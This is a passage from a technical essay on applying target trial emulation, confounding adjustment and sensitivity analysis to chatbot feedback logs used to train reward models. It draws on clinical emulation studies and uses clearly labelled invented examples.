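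Two flawless trials of the same size and question would agree about 83% of the time by the measure in the fourth column and 95% by the one in the fifth. The close imitations in RCT-DUPLICATE came close to these rates. By a third measure, 75% of all 32 emulations led to the same conclusion about statistical significance as their trials. Fan and colleagues quote 56%, which leaves out partial agreement.

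The project's results also show that adjustment can work. A trial of an osteoporosis drug found a hazard ratio of 0.59. The unadjusted records gave 1.08, which would suggest the drug had no benefit, but matching brought the estimate down to 0.72.

Both sets of figures may overstate how well emulations would match trials on new questions. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose main confounders appeared in the records, and they sorted emulations into close and loose after seeing the results. In the broader review, researchers may have been less likely to publish emulations that disagreed with a known trial. RCT-DUPLICATE included two emulations completed before the trial results were public, and both agreed well with the trials. But Fan and colleagues cite a prominent emulation about treating older heart attack patients whose result a later trial did not confirm.

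A trial and its emulation can also disagree for reasons other than confounding. Some trials required patients to stop their usual medication on entry, which rarely happens in ordinary care, so the emulation estimated a somewhat different effect. A reanalysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs found that this and two other differences, starting treatment in hospital and delayed drug effects, explained much of the variation in agreement.

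### Emulation without the important confounders

Target trial emulation removes design errors but not confounding by unmeasured causes. Dickerman, García-Albéniz and Hernán (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Target trial emulation for regulatory and clinical decision making in cancer*. Vart (2026) argues in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that even the word "emulation" suggests too close a likeness to a randomised trial.

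The heart failure study by Fan and colleagues shows how serious the problem can be. They used British records from 2010 to 2015 to emulate a new trial every month, comparing patients who started a drug with those who continued with usual care. Beta-blockers, which reduce deaths in this kind of heart failure, were the positive control. Digoxin was the negative control, since it had no clear effect on deaths in the DIG trial. The team then tried four ways of adjusting for confounding:

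| Estimate of the effect on deaths within two years | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Records, unadjusted | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Propensity matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Propensity weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Deep learning | 1.16 | 1.44 |

A value below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug. Targeted maximum likelihood is a doubly robust method, and the deep learning method adds a neural network that uses each patient's full medical history instead of 39 chosen variables. Better statistical methods did not remove the bias. No method found the benefit of beta-blockers, and all four made digoxin look harmful. For both drugs, the weighted estimate was further from the trial results than the unadjusted one.

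The methods were not obviously at fault. Fan and colleagues also simulated treatments and deaths for the same patients, with five illnesses as the only confounders and a true effect of 0.61. The unadjusted estimate was 1.20, but all four methods came within 0.05 of the true effect when they used data on all five illnesses. The weighted estimate rose to 0.78 when the researchers withheld data on two of the illnesses.

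Doctors grade heart failure by how much it limits a patient's daily activity. This grade was probably important, but it was missing from the real records of over 95% of patients, so the team couldn't adjust for it. Timing may have added to the problem. Patients often start a new drug because they have just got worse, whereas those who didn't start one may have been having an ordinary month.

Differences between the patients in the records and those in the DIG trial are a less likely explanation for the digoxin result. Most of the patients in the records who started digoxin had atrial fibrillation, while nobody in the trial did. But when Fan and colleagues analysed patients with and without atrial fibrillation separately, digoxin looked even more harmful in those without it, who were more like the patients in the trial.

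This was a hard test, because comparing a drug with usual care is more prone to confounding than comparing two drugs. RCT-DUPLICATE mostly compared drugs with each other, which may be one reason it did better. But its emulation of its only heart failure trial also failed, with a hazard ratio of 1.02 against 0.80 in the trial. Fan and colleagues recommend relying on randomised trials when the stakes are high. When a trial is impossible, they advise combining several study designs with positive and negative controls, and using sensitivity analyses to see how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

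## What would a target trial for a feedback dataset look like?

A developer could write a trial protocol for a feedback log, as epidemiologists do for medical records. No published study appears to have done this with data for training a reward model, so this section applies an established method in a way that has not been tested.

The closest published work is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which used public chat logs to estimate whether users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. Because language models generate text with some randomness, the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did after refusals and after answers, adjusting for the prompt's content and for how risky a moderation tool rated it. With the model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal, but adjustment reduced the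 gap to 3 points. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the response. Kireyev suggests using the same design for features such as length and formatting. The study did not measure how users rated responses, and it analysed each model separately.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether users would rate the current model's worked explanations above its brief answers. A worked explanation shows the steps that lead to an answer, while a brief answer gives only the result. The log contains ratings of responses from several model versions, each of which wrote both kinds.

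### Where the indication lies

In a feedback log, the indication is usually the difficulty of the prompt. Routers and users often send hard prompts to stronger models, which may also explain more. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that the difficulty of a coding project may affect both which assistant a programmer uses and whether the assistant's code works. Developers also match models to prompts when they collect feedback. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a version of the model that Meta trained mostly on code and then used to collect annotations for coding. If no other version answers coding prompts, analysts cannot use the log to separate the effect of the version from that of the topic.

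Prompts can also get harder over time, as Meta's did for Llama 3. If later versions also explain more, most explanations in the log will be answers to hard prompts.

The closest parallel to medicine arises when developers select prompts because earlier responses to them scored low, as Nie and colleagues did. This adds another error through regression to the mean. A low score is partly bad luck, so a second response to the same prompt will tend to score higher even if the model hasn't changed. A developer who compares the new scores with the old ones will credit the new version with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

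An invented log shows how much the difficulty of prompts can matter. Every user gives a rating, and the two versions write equally good answers of each kind:

| | Requests | Share answered with an explanation | Users satisfied with an explanation | Users satisfied with a brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, easy prompts | 8,000 | 10% | 75% | 80% |
| Old version, hard prompts | 2,000 | 30% | 55% | 40% |
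| Current version, easy prompts | 4,000 | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| Current version, hard prompts | 6,000 | 80% | 55% | 40% |

Explanations do slightly worse than brief answers on easy prompts and much better on hard ones. But in the log as a whole, 61% of users are satisfied with explanations and 71% with brief answers, because 69% of the explanations answered hard prompts, compared with 21% of the brief answers.

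### The protocol

| Element | Ideal trial | Emulation from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Requests to the current model that allow either kind of answer, judging by the prompt alone | The same kind of request to any version in the log |
| Treatment strategies | The current model gives a worked explanation or a brief answer | The kind of answer the version happened to give, according to a labeller who cannot see the rating |
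| Assignment | Random for each request | By the version's random choice of words, with weights for how likely it was to explain |
| Follow-up | From the request until the user rates the answer or 24 hours pass | The same |
| Outcome | A rating from every user | A thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or no rating |
| Causal contrast | The difference in satisfaction between the two kinds of answer, across the current model's requests | The difference in clicks for each version, averaged over the current model's mix of prompts |
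| Analysis plan | Compare the two groups, allowing for users who appear more than once | The same comparison with weights, which the developer specifies before seeing any ratings |

Assignment is easier to account for in a feedback log than in medical records. Doctors may choose treatments for reasons they don't write down, but once a model version has received its input, only chance determines which kind of answer it gives.

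If the developer has kept the old version and the full input, it can measure the propensity directly by having the version answer the same input 100 times. If 30 of those answers are explanations, the propensity e is about 0.3. An explanation in the log then counts 1/0.3 = 3.3 times, and a brief answer counts 1/0.7 = 1.4 times:

effect = average of [ T × J / e − (1 − T) × J / (1 − e) ]

T is 1 for an explanation and 0 for a brief answer, and J is the judgement. If fewer than 5 or more than 95 of the 100 answers are explanations, the developer should drop the request, because its weight would be large and uncertain. The remaining weights, which are for a kind of answer rather than an exact text, will not exceed 20. Weights for exact texts can run into the thousands.

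With this approach, the developer also doesn't have to identify what makes a prompt hard, because the propensity already reflects anything in the prompt that affects the kind of answer. Users' hidden tastes matter less too, because even if a user who loves explanations chooses a version known for them, chance still determines whether it gives one this time. The method fails only where a version always gives the same kind of answer, because then there is no overlap.

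Jin and Syrgkanis also rerun models on stored inputs, but to find out what each model would write. If the old version no longer exists, the developer has to estimate propensities from recorded features, as Kireyev did. Anything unrecorded that affects both the kind of answer and the rating can then bias the result.

In the invented log, the current version's requests are 40% easy and 60% hard. With that mix, explanations satisfy 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 55% = 63% of users, and brief answers satisfy 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%. Explanations are 7 points better for the current version's users, not 10 points worse. The 7 points are a weighted average of a 5-point loss on easy requests and a 15-point gain on hard ones, so a reward model should learn the two effects separately.

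The old version's explanations are relevant only if the current model's would be about as good, so the protocol first estimates the effect for each version. If the gain on hard prompts had grown from 5 points in the oldest version to 15 in the newest, the developer should rely on the newest version's estimate.

The outcome is harder to emulate because an ideal trial would ask everyone for a rating, while the log has only voluntary clicks. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), an article on medical evidence, lists this kind of problem, where the outcome affects whether it gets recorded, separately from confounding by indication. The emulation can therefore show only whether explanations get more favorable clicks.

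Many users will make several eligible requests. Each request can start a new trial, as Hansford and colleagues recommend for patients who qualify repeatedly. The analysis must then account for the similarity between ratings from the same person. In one of Kireyev's datasets, this adjustment made the standard error 6.55 times as large.

The developer should also not keep adjusting the protocol until the answer looks right. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) warns that confidence intervals become unreliable when researchers refine a protocol on the same data they use for the estimate. One solution is to split the users into two groups at random, design the protocol with one group's data and estimate the effect with the other's.

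### Four errors that are easy to make with a log

**Dropping unrated conversations** selects on something the answer may have caused, because users decide whether to rate after seeing the answer. Hansford and colleagues describe a similar error in a study that compared people who had one knee replaced with people who had both replaced. The study included only patients who supplied follow-up data a year later, so the comparison was biased if the type of surgery and lasting pain both affected who supplied it. A developer should keep every eligible request and, for each kind of answer, report the shares that got a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and no rating. These shares show whether one kind of answer gets rated more often than the other, but they don't recover the missing opinions.

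**Counting only long conversations.** A developer might keep only conversations in which the user wrote again, because they contain more information. But a good explanation can end a conversation:

| | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who write again | Dissatisfied users who write again | Satisfaction in the long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 explanations | 800 | 80 | 100 | 44% |
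| 1,000 brief answers | 600 | 240 | 200 | 55% |

Explanations satisfy more users, but in long conversations they appear to satisfy fewer. Studies of chemotherapy for colon cancer made a comparable mistake by grouping patients by how long their treatment had lasted. Hansford and colleagues report that this method gave shorter treatment a hazard ratio of 3.33, which would mean it more than tripled the death rate. With an aligned design, the ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial.

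The length of the conversation after the answer is an outcome, so eligibility can't depend on it. Earlier turns are part of the input and can be used. But they may still favour one version if the conversation always continues from the better response. To avoid this, Nie and colleagues continued each conversation from a randomly chosen response when they compared two models over several turns.

Suppose a user gets a brief answer from one version, presses "regenerate", gets an explanation from another and clicks thumbs-up. If the log stores one version and one rating per conversation, the first version may get credit for the second one's answer. If it stores only the final response, it loses the evidence that the first answer failed. The rating should be recorded for the response the user was viewing, and the regeneration should be recorded as an outcome of the first answer.

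In Kireyev's data, 41% of users' next messages after refusals by GPT-3.5-turbo were empty ones that made the model try again. These counted as continued use, and users of that model appeared 8 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Human edits cause a similar problem. For Llama 3, annotators could improve the response they preferred, and Meta ranked the edited text, which no model version had written alone, above both originals.

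Treating the version as one treatment can combine the effects of several changes, because a new version can differ in its hidden instructions, length limits and interface as well as in the model itself. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Mistral moved its chatbot's users to a new interface. The main visible change was a renamed option, but the chatbot's comments became three to four times as long, and the average score it gave presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Mistral didn't state which model was behind the new interface, so the cause is unclear.

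*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of using one conversational system rather than another from the effect of a feature of the conversation. The developer's question is about a feature, so the protocol compares explanations with brief answers from the same version. A single feature can still include variants with different effects. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev found that short refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6, so a developer should estimate the effects of short and long explanations separately.

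### Diagnostics, in order

The first three checks don't use ratings, so the developer can run them before looking at any results and fix the design without knowing which answer each fix would favour.

| Check | Computation | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the version | Train a classifier to identify the version from features of the prompt and rater, and compute its AUC on held-out requests | AUC well above 0.5 |
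| 2. Standardised differences | For each feature, divide the difference between the two groups' averages by √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2), where s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations, before and after weighting | More than 0.1 in either direction after weighting |
| 3. Overlap plot | Draw a histogram of the propensities for each group, and compute the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) | Many propensities near 0 or 1, or an effective size below about 100 |
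| 4. Anchor responses | Have each batch of raters judge the same old responses, and subtract the first batch's average from each later one | A change larger than chance would explain |
| 5. Negative control | Repeat the analysis with an outcome that the answer could not have affected | An effect clearly different from zero |
| 6. Positive control | Repeat the analysis for a change whose effect is known from a randomised test | An estimate that disagrees with the test |

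In the invented log, 60% of the current version's prompts are hard, compared with 20% of the old version's. A classifier that predicts the version from difficulty alone would have an AUC of 0.70. This suggests possible bias but doesn't prove it, because a feature that predicts the version may have no effect on ratings. Bias is also possible with an AUC of 0.5, since the log may omit an important feature.

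The standardised difference in difficulty between explanations and brief answers is 1.1 before weighting. After weighting, 40% of the prompts in each group are hard, so the difference is zero. Epidemiologists commonly use 0.1 as the limit for an acceptable difference. The developer should also check features that it didn't use to calculate the weights, such as prompt length, to see whether the weights balance those too.

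If 990 explanations have a weight of 1 and 10 have a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 39. Kireyev required an effective sample size of at least 100, at least 500 refusals and a reasonably narrow confidence interval, and 6 of 19 datasets failed. One of the six came from Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of the risky prompts. Nearly half of those prompts had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9, so the model had answered too few comparable prompts.

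### Anchor responses and changing raters

Anchor responses are needed because raters can become stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing models that never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same person, and new voters started out stricter than earlier ones had. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by keeping the same raters or by replacing them.

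This drift can hide real progress. The researchers estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, but the share of all votes saying that both answers were bad was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Comparisons drifted much less. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Pooling thumbs-up data from different periods is therefore riskier than pooling preference data.

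Visitors kept writing new prompts, and the vote log doesn't include their text, so harder prompts could explain part of the rise. The rise for easy English prompts was smaller but still clear, at 1.30 points a month. Anchors avoid this uncertainty by keeping both the prompt and the response fixed.

A developer might choose 200 old prompts and keep an explanation and a brief answer for each. Raters in every batch would judge all 400 responses without knowing that they were anchors. If about 60% of ratings are positive, the change between two batches has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A drift of 1.71 points a month would be hard to see after one month but fairly clear after six, when it would total about 10 points. These figures are slightly optimistic because events can affect many raters at once. In the Arena study, allowing for shared weekly shocks more than doubled the standard error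 of the trend.

If all anchors drift equally, the developer can subtract that drift from the other ratings in the batch. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction. For each frequently judged model, they used votes on other models to estimate the drift, then subtracted it. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the drift was common to all models.

A single correction doesn't work if raters' taste has changed. If ratings of the anchor explanations fall by 2 points and those of the brief answers by 8, correcting all ratings by the average change would leave them biased towards explanations. The developer should then compare the two kinds of answer only within a batch. New instructions to raters can cause such a change. For example, Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines after version 12 of its chat model used too many emojis. Anchors with and without emojis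 would show how much the new guidelines changed the ratings.

Anchors work only for hired raters, because users rate answers to their own questions. To measure drift among users, a developer would have to keep an old version running for a small share of them.

### Comparisons with a known answer

The last rating each user gave before the request is a good negative control for the explanation question, because an answer can't affect an earlier rating. If users who got explanations had already been 5 points more positive, the groups differ in some way that the weights don't correct. If the developer includes that earlier rating in the weighting, the check will tend to pass whether or not other differences remain.

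Meta could use its own randomised tests as a positive control. Nie and colleagues report that engagement depth rose by 18.2% with version 11 and 11.2% with version 14, but fell with version 12. Meta would apply the method to users outside the tests, comparing their behaviour before and after each release, and see whether it gave similar results. Version 12 is important because a method that finds an improvement in every new version would seem accurate on the other two. But success would provide little evidence about explanations, because these tests measured the effect of whole versions on engagement.

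The French website compar:IA offers a test that is closer to the effect of a single feature. It chose at random whether to show a new response gradually or a stored one all at once. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same prompt, a response shown all at once was 25.8 points less likely to win a decisive vote because of how it was shown. A researcher could ignore the record of the random choice and compare stored responses with all others, adjusting for the prompt because stored responses exist only for prompts that people repeat. The researcher could then check whether the result comes close to 25.8 points.

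### What the log has to record

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The full input, including earlier turns, hidden instructions and remembered context | Rerunning the old version and calculating propensities |
| The exact model version, its sampling settings and any router's decision | Comparing answers from the same version under the same conditions |
| An identifier for every response, including regenerated and edited ones | Linking each rating to the right response |
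| The times of the request, response and rating, and how the response appeared | Setting the start of follow-up and checking for effects of delivery |
| A coded identifier for each user or rater, and the instructions raters had | Allowing for repeated ratings, running the negative control and tracing drift |
| The rule that selected each prompt, with its probability | Correcting for prompts chosen because they were hard or scored low |
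| Unrated responses, and whether the interface asked for a rating | Measuring selective feedback |
| Labels for anchors and randomised tests | Running the fourth and sixth checks |

Public datasets lack some of the information needed to emulate a target trial. According to Kireyev, LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps, user identifiers or sampling settings, even though users could change the settings. WildChat records all three, so Kireyev could adjust for time and repeated users there. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that answer style and response speed may bias its votes, and that users' voting behaviour is not fully observable.

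The selection rule is easy to forget. When Nie and colleagues sampled user traffic, they capped any one character at 3% of conversations and required at least 10% of the samples to be first turns. Such rules are sensible, but without a record of them, nobody can later work out how the sample differs from the original traffic.

The full input is also the most sensitive field, since it may contain personal details from past chats. A developer could generate the 100 answers soon after each sampled request, save the propensity and delete the input. The propensity would still be available after the old version is gone, but nobody could then check it or calculate one for a different feature.

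### Objections to the approach

One objection is that text is too complex to be a treatment, because no two explanations are alike and there may be no single effect to estimate. Kireyev faces the same problem with refusals and defines the effect as the difference made by getting one of the model's typical refusals instead of one of its typical answers. This definition suits a developer who can instruct a model to explain more but can't control every word.

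The objection still partly holds, because the protocol estimates the average effect of one feature, while a reward model has to score every response. Repeating the procedure for hundreds of features would be impractical, so it is more useful for checking a few features that the developer suspects. The developer can compare each feature's effect on the reward model's score with the effect the protocol estimates.

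Labelling errors also reduce the measured effect. Kireyev's two AI labellers agreed on 89% of responses. If a labeller mistakes 10% of each kind of answer for the other, and both kinds are equally common, an effect of 7 points will look like 5.6.

A second objection is that a new trial is often quick and easy to run. The developer could instruct the current model to explain its answers for a random half of eligible requests and have a result within weeks, much as Meta did when it tested new versions on users. Kireyev agrees that a randomised test is preferable for measuring effects across a whole population of users.

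Some questions are harder to test this way. Companies that build on another firm's model can't change how often it refuses, and testing fewer refusals would mean answering risky requests. Nobody can run a new trial on a version that no longer exists. Jin and Syrgkanis note that randomising the choice of model disrupts users, which keeps such experiments small. A new trial also wouldn't show which of a developer's old ratings are confounded, which the developer has to know before reusing them. For the question about explanations, however, a developer with a live product should simply run the trial.

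## How wrong could the answer be if an important cause was not recorded?

A developer who can't run a new trial can't tell from the log alone whether an unrecorded cause has biased a comparison. But the developer can use sensitivity analysis to calculate from the log how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion. This involves assuming a limit on the strength of unrecorded causes and working out the range of answers that remains possible.

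The method comes from the debate over smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that, to explain the whole link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). An effect that strong seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

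### A ten-point lead

Suppose users choose between two model versions and each user rates the one they chose. Of the users who chose the first version, 60% approve of it, compared with 50% for the second. Based on everything in the log, each user was equally likely to choose either version, so the estimated propensity e is one half.

Let e₀ be the propensity the developer would calculate if it also knew the hidden causes. The assumption is that hidden causes multiply or divide the odds of getting a version by at most Γ:

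1/Γ ≤ [e₀ / (1 − e₀)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a user's true odds of choosing the first version could be anywhere from 1/2 to 2, so e₀ is between 1/3 and 2/3. The developer doesn't have to specify what the hidden causes are, how many there are or how they affect ratings.

Inverse-propensity weighting counts each rating 1/e₀ times. Rearranging the inequality gives the limits on this weight:

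1 + (1/Γ)(1 − e)/e ≤ 1/e₀ ≤ 1 + Γ(1 − e)/e

When e is one half, the weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. The highest possible approval comes from giving every thumbs-up the largest weight and every thumbs-down the smallest. If p is the approval in the log, then

highest approval = p(1 + Γ) / [p(1 + Γ) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/Γ)]

Swapping the two weights gives the lowest possible approval rate. Since (1 + Γ) is Γ times (1 + 1/Γ), the formula multiplies or divides the odds of approval by Γ. The first version's odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. At Γ = 2, they could be from 0.75 to 3, which means an approval rate of 43% to 75%.

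| Γ | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 58–62% | 48–52% |
| 1.22 | 55–65% | 45–55% |
| 2 | 43–75% | 33–67% |
| 4 | 27–86% | 20–80% |

The ranges meet when the first version's lowest odds, 1.5/Γ, equal the second's highest odds, Γ. That happens at Γ = √1.5, or about 1.22. A hidden cause could therefore erase the ten-point lead by raising some users' chance of choosing the first version from 50% to 55% and lowering others' to 45%.

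Collecting more ratings does not narrow these ranges, because they do not come from sampling error. To include sampling error too, Zhao and colleagues randomly resample the log many times and calculate the range for each resample. The final range runs from a low percentile of the lower ends to a high percentile of the upper ends.

These ranges are slightly too wide. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) proves that the simple method nearly always includes answers that the data rule out. In this example, half of all users chose the first version, so their weights must average 2 to represent everyone. Giving the 60% who approve a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1.5 makes the average 2.4, so those weights are impossible. With the correct average, the first version's range at Γ = 2 shrinks to 45–70%, and the lead disappears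 at Γ = 1.25 instead of 1.22.

A log of 1,000 users shows what such a hidden cause could look like:

| | Chose the first version | Chose the second version |
|---|---|---|
| 550 users who would approve of either version | 300 | 250 |
| 450 users who would approve of neither | 200 | 250 |

In the log, the first version has 60% approval and the second has 50%, although the two are equally good. The odds of choosing the first version are 1.2 among easily pleased users and 0.8 among the others. The odds of 0.8 are further from even, by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

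### Rare versions and rare clicks

The range also depends on what share of users chose the version. If 10% of users had chosen the first version, 60% approval at Γ = 2 would be compatible with anything from 30% to 84%. If 90% had chosen it, the range would be only 56–63%, because few users' opinions of it would be missing.

The same formula applies to ratings that users never gave, but the propensity is now the chance that a user clicks. In the earlier example of selective feedback, 32% of clicks were positive although 70% of users were satisfied. The click rates correspond to a Γ of about 2.4, which gives a range of 8% to 71% for the share of satisfied users. This range contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use. Sensitivity analysis is therefore more informative when the unrecorded cause affects which version users chose than when it affects whether they clicked.

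A developer that compares two kinds of answer from the same saved version needs no Γ, because it can measure that propensity directly.

### How large could Γ be?

Γ can't be estimated from the log, so the developer has to judge which values are plausible. A common approach is to compare hidden causes with recorded ones. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what attracts positive feedback online, compared them by the share of variation each explains. The strongest recorded confounder explained 12%. For all but one of the estimated effects, a hidden confounder would have to explain more than 13% to remove the effect. This is only slightly more than the strongest recorded one, and hidden causes may be stronger than recorded ones. In the British heart failure records, for example, the missing grade of severity was probably among the most important causes.

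Randomised data provide a better guide. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) examines a job-training programme that randomised eligibility, and uses the range of effects implied by that randomisation as a benchmark for choosing the limit on hidden confounding. A developer could use an old randomised test in a similar way. If the test found 55% approval where the log had 60%, with propensities of one half, Γ was at least 1.2 for that pair of versions. It could be larger for another pair.

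### When users decide at every turn

So far, each user has chosen a version only once. In a long conversation, a user may be able to switch versions at every turn and then give a single rating at the end. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) show in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that hidden confounding at every step can make such data nearly useless.

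Their Γ compares the odds in two hidden groups, so in the log of 1,000 users it would be 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. In their example, the outcome depends only on a hidden trait that half of people have, so the decisions have no effect on it. At each step, people with the trait choose the first option with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ), and the others choose it with probability 1/(1 + √Γ). After T steps, the odds of a good outcome among people who always chose the first option are Γ^(T/2).

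If Γ = 2 in conversations, users with the trait choose the first version on 59% of turns and users without it on 41%. The correct estimate of approval for the first version is 50%, but standard off-policy evaluation would give 59% after one turn, 85% after five and 97% after ten. Even at Γ = 1.1, it would give 62% after ten turns. Unless the developer can rule out even very weak hidden causes, almost any difference between versions in long conversations could be due to which users chose each version.

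If a hidden cause affects only one known decision, the problem is much smaller because the bias doesn't multiply from turn to turn. This assumption would be reasonable if users picked a version at the start of a conversation and a router then made all later choices from recorded information. Namkoong and colleagues first derive a simple lower bound by dividing every positive outcome by Γ and multiplying every negative one by Γ. Their tighter bound also requires the hidden reweighting to average 1. They calculate it by fitting a prediction model in which squared errors count Γ times as much when the outcome falls below the prediction.

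They tested both bounds on simulated patients, whose true outcomes under each treatment are known:

- **Sepsis.** The question was whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when unrecorded illnesses might influence the doctor. The true Γ was 5. The tighter bounds showed antibiotics to be better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bounds could do so only up to 1.75.
- **Autism.** One strategy started with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who were progressing slowly. The other used the device throughout. With a true Γ of 2, standard evaluation favoured the first strategy even in a version of the simulation where it was worse. The tighter bound correctly warned that confounding could explain its lead. Where the first strategy really was better, the bound confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2.

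These results show that tighter bounds can turn an inconclusive analysis into a useful one. But the researchers knew which decision was confounded, and they report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps because of poor overlap.

### Training for the worst case

A developer can also use the range to train a policy whose worst-case result is as good as possible. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the worst case, and training with it is more stable than training with a numerical search for the worst case.

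In their simulations, the cautious method did slightly worse than an ordinary doubly robust method when confounding was weak, but better when it was strong. At a true Γ of 2, their policy beat random treatment by 1.12 points, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary method. At a true Γ of 6, the margins were 0.89 and 0.18. Their method was given the true Γ in this comparison, but in a separate test it still beat the ordinary method when the assumed value was wrong.

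They also added confounding to data from a randomised stroke trial by removing 60% of untreated patients with high blood pressure and 60% of aspirin patients with low blood pressure, then deleting the blood pressure column. Their method found the best treatment policy, and it did best with Γ set to 24. If the trial's four treatments were equally common, the deletions changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of at most about three. The Γ that produces the best policy is therefore not an estimate of how strong the confounding is.

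Researchers can even train an agent without choosing a Γ. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of an agent that learns Pong from an expert's recorded play but can't see the opponent. The expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better than they are. For every move the expert didn't make, the paper's algorithm assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next situation. It outperformed the standard algorithm in twelve Atari games with hidden information. A chatbot has far more possible responses than a game has moves, so assuming the worst about every response missing from the log would leave little to learn from.

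### Instruments in a feedback log

With extra information, a developer can get a single estimate instead of a range. One source of that information is an instrument, which influences the version a user gets but has no other connection to the rating. Random routing is the clearest example. It is a randomised trial if users can't switch versions, and the randomly assigned default is still an instrument if they can.

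Suppose a developer makes the first version the default for a random half of 10,000 users:

| Default | Share who use the first version | Approval, whichever version they use |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 80% | 57% |
| Second version | 30% | 54% |

The default raised use of the first version by 50 points and approval by 3. If the default affects approval only by changing which version people use, the first version is 3/0.5 = 6 points better. This estimate applies only to users who go along with the default, and it assumes that nobody chooses a version because it isn't the default. Users who always pick the same version don't affect the estimate.

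The 3-point difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 6-point effect has a standard error of about 2 points. If the default changed the choice of only one user in 20, the standard error of the effect would be about 20 points, which is too large for the result to be useful.

An instrument also fails if it affects ratings other than through which model is used. For example, a banner announcing the new model could change users' expectations as well as which model they choose. Switching to a backup model when servers are busy is also a flawed instrument, because busy hours bring different users and slower responses.

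Instruments are harder to find for training a reward model. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* recommends them for separating the quality of a response from surface features such as length and a confident tone. But a random default gives only the overall difference between two versions, and to estimate the effects of several features, a developer needs at least as many instruments as features. A random hidden instruction to be brief would change the length of responses, but probably also their completeness, so a developer could not use it to separate the effects of the two.

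### Two imperfect signals of the same cause

Proximal inference needs two proxies, which are recorded signals related to the hidden cause. One may be related to the choice of version but must not affect the rating except through that choice. The other may be related to the rating, but the version must not affect it.

In the earlier example of concise answers, approval in the log is 82% because most users who choose the concise model like concision. If everyone received concise answers, approval would be 70%.

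Suppose the log also contains two signals, each of which matches a user's taste 75% of the time: the kind of model they chose last month, and whether they said at sign-up that they like short answers. The table covers users who chose the concise model this time:

| Choice last month | Said they like short answers | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Concise model | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| Other model | 53.6% | 72.9% |

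Between the two groups, approval rises by 0.8 points for each point in the share who said they like short answers. The developer can therefore write

h(W) = 0.3 + 0.8W

where W is 1 for users who said they like short answers and 0 for the rest. Averaging h over either group gives that group's approval. Statisticians call h a bridge function, because it replaces the hidden taste with something in the log. Across all users, whichever model they chose, 50% said they like short answers, so the estimate is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 70%, which is correct. Ordinary adjustment for the sign-up answer, as if it were the user's true taste, would give 80%.

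The calculation depends on several assumptions that we can't confirm from the log. Last month's choice must not affect today's rating directly, as it would if users got used to short answers. The sign-up answer can influence which model a user picks only through taste. A user's next message can't replace the sign-up answer, because the response influences that message.

The signals must also contain enough information about the hidden cause, a condition called completeness. For example, a yes-or-no answer has too few values to represent three tastes. If each signal matched users' taste only 55% of the time, the two groups' sign-up answers would differ by 0.6 points, and a small sampling error could make the estimate badly wrong.

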